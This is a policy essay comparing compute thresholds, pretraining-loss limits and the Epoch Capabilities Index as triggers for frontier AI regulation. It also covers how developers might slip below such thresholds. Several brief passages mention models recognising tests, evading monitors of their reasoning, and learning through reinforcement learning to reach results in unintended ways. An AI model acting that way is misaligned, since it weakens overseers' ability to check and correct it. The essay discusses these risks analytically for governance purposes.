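If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million and one of 10^25 FLOP about $14 million. So even if chip prices don't fall, a well-funded start-up could be able to afford to train a capability in early 2028 that only a handful of companies can afford to train today.

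These calculations use one efficiency figure for every capability, though efficiency varies between them. Part of the measured gain may also come from training new models on the output of stronger ones, which a developer at the frontier cannot do. The first model with a new ability may therefore still need a very large run, while later models trained on its output need much less. Nesov's guesses about Claude fit this pattern. He supposes that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods are three times as efficient. If so, a model of the same strength would still take about 10^26 FLOP today.

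The rate could also rise. McCandlish expects capabilities to improve faster as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs barely grow. If AI doubled the pace of that research, a sixfold gain would take six months, and the drop from 10^26 to 10^25 would take less than eight.

### More models above the threshold

Growing budgets cause the opposite drift, pushing more and more models over a fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. They also expect the number of models added to rise each year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Its own projections probably undercount,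 because developers are less likely to publish details of models that are far from the frontier.

People had this drift in mind when California wrote its law. The law firm Orrick warned in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that the law could cover more developers as computing got cheaper and investment grew. Few seem to have worried that frontier models might stay below 10^26 operations.

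Kumar and Manning's April 2025 forecast depends on how fast training runs grow. If other leading developers have also been getting better results from smaller runs, fewer models will exceed 10^26 FLOP than they expected. But the two kinds of drift can easily happen together. An efficient company could train one of the world's best models with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and not have to publish a transparency report on it, while a less efficient company that uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on a mediocre model would have to publish one. Raising the threshold to exempt the second company would leave both exempt, and lowering it to cover the first would cover both, so neither change would make the law apply only to the more dangerous model.

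### What the count leaves out

One way to train a capable model with little compute is distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher". Suppose a teacher with a trillion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of training material. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this requires 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Training a student with 50 billion parameters on those tokens takes another 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

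European law counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, so the student's total is 2.3 × 10^25 operations and the law presumes a systemic risk. If the developer counts only the student's own training, the total is far below every threshold. SB 53 mentions the original training run and later modifications but not the generation of synthetic data by the teacher, so a Californian developer could argue for the lower figure. Neither method counts the compute used to train the teacher, though most of the student's ability comes from the teacher. New York's original bill had covered expensive distilled models separately.

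Reinforcement learning poses a different difficulty, because an operation used for it does not have the same effect as one used for pretraining. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares how much a model can learn from each. In pretraining, every token offers about three bits of new information. In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, the model gets at most one bit per attempt, and an attempt at a long task can take a million tokens. An attempt of that length provides about a millionth as much information per operation as pretraining, or less.

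Yet reinforcement learning produced much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming. According to the essay, this is because reinforcement learning teaches a narrow skill in depth, whereas pretraining gives a model a bit of everything. Of two models with the same total of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, one could therefore be a broad generalist and the other exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. A government worried about cyberattacks would want to know which it was dealing with, but it couldn't tell from the total.

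Compute that a model uses after release doesn't count toward the thresholds, whether the model uses it to reason for longer about a problem or to make a hundred attempts and keep the best. In AISI's cyber tests, models' results kept improving as their token budgets grew, although their training compute stayed the same.

Developers can also stay below a threshold by dividing the work among several models. A company that trains a programming model, a biology model and a planning model, each with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, has no frontier model under California law, even if software sends each request to the right model and users see a single system. Compute used in experiments to learn how to train a model efficiently doesn't count towards any particular model either, and a company may run many such experiments before its final training run.

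A gap can also arise when two companies train the same model. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another improves it with 2 × 10^25 more. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the improved model seems to be a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute on the model to meet the threshold. On a plain reading, neither company has, so the model has no frontier developer. The result would be similar under the EU's guidelines, where the second company would not become a provider because it used less than a third of the original compute.

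How often developers do this deliberately will depend on how burdensome the duties are. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish information, and it caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. Few companies would weaken a model that cost $140 million to train just to avoid writing a report. The incentive would be much stronger if a law required approval before release or allowed the state to stop a training run.

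Outsiders can rarely check training compute figures because developers usually keep them secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish conceded that publishing Anthropic's figures has a downside. Nesov, who makes detailed estimates from prices and hardware, had put the original training of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 operations, but he now thinks it took much less. His earlier figure placed those models well over California's threshold, but they were probably under it.

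### A first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute as an initial filter. They argue that regulators should use it to detect potentially risky models, then examine those models through tests and risk assessments. They want the test results, rather than the number of FLOP, to help decide which safeguards a model needs. They also want regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures.

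Compute has an advantage over capability tests as a filter because developers know it in advance. Companies reserve chips months before a large run, and the AI Act relies on this when it requires developers to give notice once they learn that a model will cross the threshold. Capability tests can't begin until the model exists, and by then somebody may already have stolen it, or the developer may be using it internally. Compute is also easy to calculate, and because large runs are expensive, a high threshold tends not to affect small companies and universities.

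Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that governments had not justified the thresholds they chose. Smaller, newer models often beat larger, older ones, and techniques applied after training improve a model without adding much to its FLOP count. She expected fixed thresholds to miss the risks they were meant to catch.

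DeepSeek-V3 supports her argument. It was below the EU's threshold but outperformed the original GPT-4 on most common tests. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold and six times what DeepSeek-V3 used. Anthropic's disclosure is stronger support because it concerns frontier models, not cheaper imitations of what others had already achieved.

Heim and Koessler's defence survives this only where a second stage follows the filter. That stage can release a harmless model with little harm done, but it never begins for a dangerous model that the filter misses unless the law provides another way in. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model that is below the threshold. SB 53 has no such provision, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, regardless of its test results. The case for compute as a first filter therefore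 supports the European rule much better than the Californian one.

### Changing the number

The AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months (or six, if they extend the period). The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to amend it. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a three-month delay matters fairly little, because efficiency improves by a factor of only about 1.6 in that time. The Commission does not seem to have used this power so far.

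The Commission can also designate a model, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria include the model's size, the quality of its training data, its test results, its autonomy and its reach. The law presumes a wide reach once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Designation can cover distilled models and unusually efficient ones, but it takes evidence and time, and a developer can't know beforehand whether the Commission will act.

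California's law requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, with a first report due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute does well on the first two criteria but badly on the third, as Anthropic's disclosure showed. The department stopped taking public comments on 1 June 2026, six months before that disclosure.

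The department can only recommend changes. An earlier version of the bill would have let the state's attorney general update the definition of a large developer, but the legislature removed this power. SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set the compute threshold for fine-tuned models by regulation, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. If the department recommends a new threshold in January 2027 and the legislature passes it that autumn, it might apply from January 2028. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, models would by then need only a sixth of the compute they needed at the time of the recommendation to perform equally well.

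Anthropic called SB 53's threshold of 10^26 a starting point when it supported the bill. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that a federal bill, which he says Anthropic wrote, "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he puts the training compute of the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

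Anthropic's disclosure, published a few days later, casts doubt on that comparison because it shows that some frontier models are within a factor of ten of 10^25. Sacks has a better point about the future, since Kumar and Manning's forecast implies that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028. The number of start-ups a bill would burden would then depend mostly on its other conditions. A revenue test like California's would exempt nearly all of them.

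### Relative thresholds and rules for companies

A threshold could also adjust automatically. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They estimated that it would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, a nearly constant number that a regulator could handle. The rule resembles the 2000 proposal to base export controls on a list of the world's fastest computers.

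A relative threshold would do little about efficient models, however. If the largest training run so far is 10^27, as Sacks supposes, the threshold is 10^26, and most of the Claude models of 2026 are below it. A run of 3 × 10^27 by one company would raise the threshold to 3 × 10^26 and exempt competitors whose models were as dangerous as before. Developers would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its owner has good reason to keep secret, so the regulator would have to collect the figures in confidence and announce the resulting threshold.

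Another option is to regulate companies instead of models, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Under their proposal, a company's spending on AI research and development would trigger regulation. Michigan's House Bill 4668 takes a similar approach. According to the Reason Foundation, the bill has no compute threshold and covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any single model.

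Such a rule would apply to every Claude model, whether Anthropic had written "most" or "all" in its statement. A company couldn't avoid it by dividing a model into three or by using distillation. The rule would also cover the company's conduct before any model is finished, including how it uses AI in its own research. But it would miss a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply, which efficiency gains make more likely every year. According to SB 53's own findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

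The choice of financial measure also matters, because a test based on revenue exempts a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing yet, while a test based on spending would include it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that preceded SB 53, questioned thresholds based only on the developer and preferred compute combined with other measures. A drawback of SB 53's own combination is that a company becomes subject to the law through a single large model but then owes reports only on models of that size. California could close much of this gap without a new threshold by keeping the same entry test and extending the duties to everything a large frontier developer releases.

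According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie report on how to implement SB 53, the choice of which companies to cover is still open. On 18 November 2026 California published recommendations that go much further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and release, and a power to order shutdowns in an emergency. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, intends to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January.

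If "all AI companies" is meant literally, the baseline wouldn't depend on compute, so a company couldn't avoid it through efficient training or distillation. But the state would then have to deal with thousands of companies, most of which will never train anything dangerous, and it would need a way to decide which to examine first.

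## Measures without a human yardstick: pretraining loss and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A compute threshold applies to the amount of computation used in training, so a developer that trains efficiently can build a stronger model without crossing it. In November and December 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic debated whether to limit pretraining loss instead, which is a result of training: the average error a model makes when it predicts text. The Epoch Capabilities Index also measures results, by combining a model's scores on many tests, and neither measure needs a human baseline.

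### From predictions to perplexity

To measure loss, a tester takes text that the model hasn't seen and looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that after "I" a model gives "really" a probability of 1/4, then gives "like" 1/2 and "chocolate" 1/8. The loss on each token is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, and the model's loss is the average:

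(−ln(1/4) − ln(1/2) − ln(1/8)) / 3 = (1.386 + 0.693 + 2.079) / 3 = 1.386

Researchers also call this average the log-perplexity. The perplexity is e^1.386, or 4, which means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

Prediction is closely related to compression. An ideal code uses two bits for a token with a probability of 1/4, one bit for 1/2 and three bits for 1/8, so this model could store the three tokens in six bits, and a model that predicted them better would need fewer.

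### OpenAI's proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that most AI techniques only make use of the intelligence that comes from training such a predictor on a huge amount of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), he therefore proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's figures, although they show competitors where the company stands.

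*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These figures imply that the typical probability (the geometric mean) each model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70, where that probability is about one half, but he doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage in full. Pachocki also expects models to get better at recognising tests, and today's methods of checking their alignment to work less well. He proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they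 can understand and monitor AI well enough. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

He didn't say that the first limit should be 0.70, and defenders of the idea told Davidmanheim that it wasn't yet a specific proposal. But loss suits the danger he describes, because OpenAI's research found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down. Loss may therefore be a better proxy for how hard a model is to monitor than for how capable it is overall.

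A limit on loss could also cover efficiently trained models that a compute threshold would miss. Magic, a company that develops coding models, reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model on private code with about a fiftieth of the training compute. A compute threshold could cover DeepSeek's model and exempt Magic's, whereas a limit on that loss would treat them alike. Developers can also measure loss during pretraining, so they could stop a run when it reaches the limit.

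### Seven times faster

Two days after Pachocki's post, METR published an analysis of his data by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They report that the data cover 13 models, all tested on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase. They left out one internal model and fitted two straight lines to the rest, one for the models before February 2026 and one for those since. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year in the first period and has fallen by about 0.156 a year in the second, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months, compared with almost three years at the old rate.

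The factor of seven is less certain than the change of direction. Log-perplexity fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A single straight line therefore fits the early period badly, and starting the line at GPT-4 would make the recent acceleration look even greater.

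The measurements may also be flawed. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for OpenAI's switch between GPT-4 and GPT-4o to a new tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

Another possible explanation is that recent models train on more code and so do better on a test made of code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight models on code, web text and other material, and found that the choice of material made little difference to how loss related to capability. That makes the explanation less likely, though OpenAI's models may differ.

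Even if the factor of seven is right, capabilities aren't necessarily improving seven times as fast. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI links the speedup to models that reason before they answer and to more reinforcement learning. A regulator who watched only the loss curve in 2024 and 2025 would have missed most of this progress.

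### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing his own company's loss curve, which goes back to the first Claude model of 2023. The Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) says the curve includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2 in overall capability.

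Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it alone as a limit, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. The table combines figures from his article, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), with Epoch AI's scores for the same models.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's version of the index | Epoch AI's index |
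|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost the same as 3.7 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Almost the same as 3.5 | 140 | 139 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 144 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 136 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss but differ by at least 16 points on either index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is clearly less capable. Loss also does not reflect how long a finished model reasons. Epoch AI scores Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 138 when it answers directly and 142.5 when it can reason at length first, although its pretraining loss is the same in both cases.

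Ivanov estimated how much this matters, using 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's index score from its loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models in general. Three years of such gains would add about 21 points, roughly the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A fixed loss limit, too, would therefore allow more capable models every year.

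Ivanov infers that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. The real effect could be smaller, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would move researchers and computing power to reinforcement learning. It could also be larger if some of the downloadable models had improved by learning from the answers of stronger models, which a cap would have prevented anyone from building. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

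Kaplan also objects that developers could game the number through the way they train a model or format the test. Under a limit, they would want the loss to look high. A developer could train its model to always put 10% of its probability on a meaningless extra token, then use software to discard that token for customers. Every real token would have nine-tenths of its former probability, so the loss would rise by −ln(0.9), or 0.105. A model that had reached 0.69 would measure about 0.80, and customers would notice no difference. At the 2026 rate, this would hide about eight months of progress.

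An auditor with access to the model could find such a crude trick quickly, though perhaps not a subtler one. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most alternatives. Training on the test text, the usual way to cheat on a test, would backfire because it lowers the loss and brings the model closer to the limit.

Kaplan also objects that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so a model may learn to get them in ways its developer did not intend. A company that reached a given level of capability with less pretraining and more reinforcement learning would comply with the limit but might end up with a less trustworthy model.

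This is a strong argument against limiting loss alone, but Pachocki's proposal also included "other measurements". According to oaoage, Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants to share data with OpenAI. The two scientists therefore disagree more about how much weight to give loss than about whether to have limits. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, rejects both approaches. He argues that companies obeying a limit on finished models would keep discovering better methods, and he would rather cap computing power.

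### Different tokens and different texts

Companies can't yet compare their pretraining losses directly, because they use different tokenisers and test sets. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token and would bring its models closer to any fixed limit.

To see why, suppose another tokeniser splits "chocolate" in the earlier example into "choc" and "olate". The model gives "choc" a probability of 1/8, and then gives "olate" a probability of almost 1. The probability of the whole sentence is practically unchanged, so the total loss is still 4.159. But that loss is now averaged over four tokens instead of three, so the average falls from 1.386 to 1.04 and the perplexity from 4 to 2.8.

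The simple solution is to divide the loss by the length of the text in bytes instead of the number of tokens. The three words and the spaces before them take up 22 bytes, so six bits of loss come to 0.27 bits per byte with either tokeniser. A lower figure is better. Agreeing on which text to use is harder. When Magic measured the base versions of four downloadable models on three kinds of text, the models' ranking depended on the kind of text.

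| Model | Private code | Research papers | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.202 | 0.404 | 0.678 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.203 | 0.406 | 0.619 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.205 | 0.421 | 0.695 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.206 | 0.415 | 0.710 |

If a rule set a limit on pretraining loss, the choice of text used to measure it would determine which company had to wait. A limit of 0.405 on research papers would stop only DeepSeek V4 Pro, while a limit of 0.65 on mathematics would stop only Nemotron 3 Ultra.

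The text also has to stay secret, or it may end up in the models' training data. OpenAI's private codebase meets that condition, but a rival can't measure its own models on it. oaoage reports that each company uses its own code, so that only the slopes of their curves are comparable. An independent tester could keep a secret collection of texts and run every company's base models on it, if the companies gave the tester access.

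### One scale for models and tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures finished models, so it does reflect reinforcement learning. Epoch AI created it because single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The method resembles item response theory, which researchers developed for testing people. In the simplest version, as Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* explains, the probability of a correct answer depends on the person's ability and the difficulty of the question. Epoch AI puts AI models in place of people and whole benchmarks in place of questions:

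performance(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is the S-shaped curve that METR also uses for its time horizon. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

In an invented example, an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, and a hard one has a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1.

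| Model | Capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 130 | 12% | 5% |
| Q | 150 | 88% | 27% |
| R | 170 | 99.8% | 73% |
| S | 180 | 99.97% | 88% |

The models don't all have to take the same tests. Suppose P has taken only the easy benchmark, S only the hard one, and Q both. With these slopes, Q's score of 88% on the easy benchmark puts it 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty, and its 27% on the hard one puts it 10 points below. The hard benchmark is therefore 20 points more difficult, so P and S can be placed on the same scale. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. One version used 1,123 results from 147 models on 39 benchmarks.

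Its data include a real example. GPT-4 scored 92% on a set of school mathematics problems but only 1% on a mock competition paper. GPT-5 scored 87% on the competition paper and 25% on FrontierMath, a much harder test. The overlapping results let Epoch AI estimate the gap between the two models, which it could not have done from the school problems or FrontierMath alone.

Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and like an Elo rating the index has no maximum. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gives Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169, and Epoch AI reported six days later that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154 a year earlier. When the index was new, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, the year's 20-point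 gain means a 16-fold increase, somewhat more than the tenfold rise per year in METR's latest figures.

### Keeping the index informative

An index without a maximum still needs benchmarks that the best models haven't mastered. On the easy benchmark above, R and S differ by only about two questions in a thousand, so luck could easily reverse their order. Mistakes in the answer key make this worse. If 2% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 98%, which on the easy benchmark corresponds to a capability of about 160, even if the model's true level is 180 or 200. Other benchmarks can correct the estimate, but only if they are hard enough.

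Epoch AI therefore has to keep adding new tests, and each addition can change old scores, because it fits all the data together. If a contract took effect at a score of 170, a recalculation that moved GPT-6 Astra from 169 to 170.5 would trigger it, even though nobody had changed the model. The contract could avoid this by specifying one published version of the index, but the benchmarks in that version would gradually saturate. The estimates are also imprecise. The interval for Gemini 3 Pro ran from 151.5 to 158.4, which is wider than the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

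Developers can raise their scores by training for popular benchmarks or by reporting only their best results. Epoch AI reduces the effect of selective reporting by running its own tests, using independent leaderboards, and requiring at least four benchmark results for each model. Training for the benchmarks is harder to correct for. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of downloadable models do this more. If so, those models are further behind than their scores suggest.

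A high ECI score is also a poor trigger for a safety rule about one particular danger, because a highly specialised model can have a low ECI and still be very capable in its own field. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity index would be a better basis for a rule about cyberattacks.

### What people still contribute

Neither measure uses human scores, but people chose or produced most of the test material. OpenAI measures loss on its employees' code, so a model gets a low loss by predicting what programmers there would write. As AI writes more of the code at such companies, a newer test set would partly measure how well a model predicts code written by other models. An old test set avoids this, but the longer a company uses it, the more likely parts of it are to leak into training data.

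Loss does well on coverage in one respect, because it has no threshold at the human level. People are bad at predicting tokens, and GPT-2 was probably already better at it in 2019, yet loss has remained informative. But it gives every token the same weight, however much the token matters to a reader. Suppose a 1,000-token proof depends on one surprising step, and one model gives the decisive token a probability of 1% while another gives it 50%. If the models do equally well on the other tokens, their losses differ by ln(50)/1,000, or about 0.004. That difference could separate a model that finds the proof from one that doesn't, which helps to explain why nobody could predict what would happen at 0.76.

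The ECI depends on people in a different way, because people write and choose its benchmarks. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are varied, widely used and economically valuable, but an ability that no benchmark tests adds nothing to a model's score. For example, if nobody has written a test of how well 5,000 copies of a model work together, that ability doesn't affect the index.

Researchers could put people on the same scale by giving them the benchmarks, since the statistical method came from human testing. The result might be hard to interpret, because tests that are hard for people aren't always hard for models. But a law could set its threshold at 170 on a specified version of the index and give the human score only in an explanatory note. If people later scored higher because they had learned to work with AI, the note would need updating but the threshold would stay the same.
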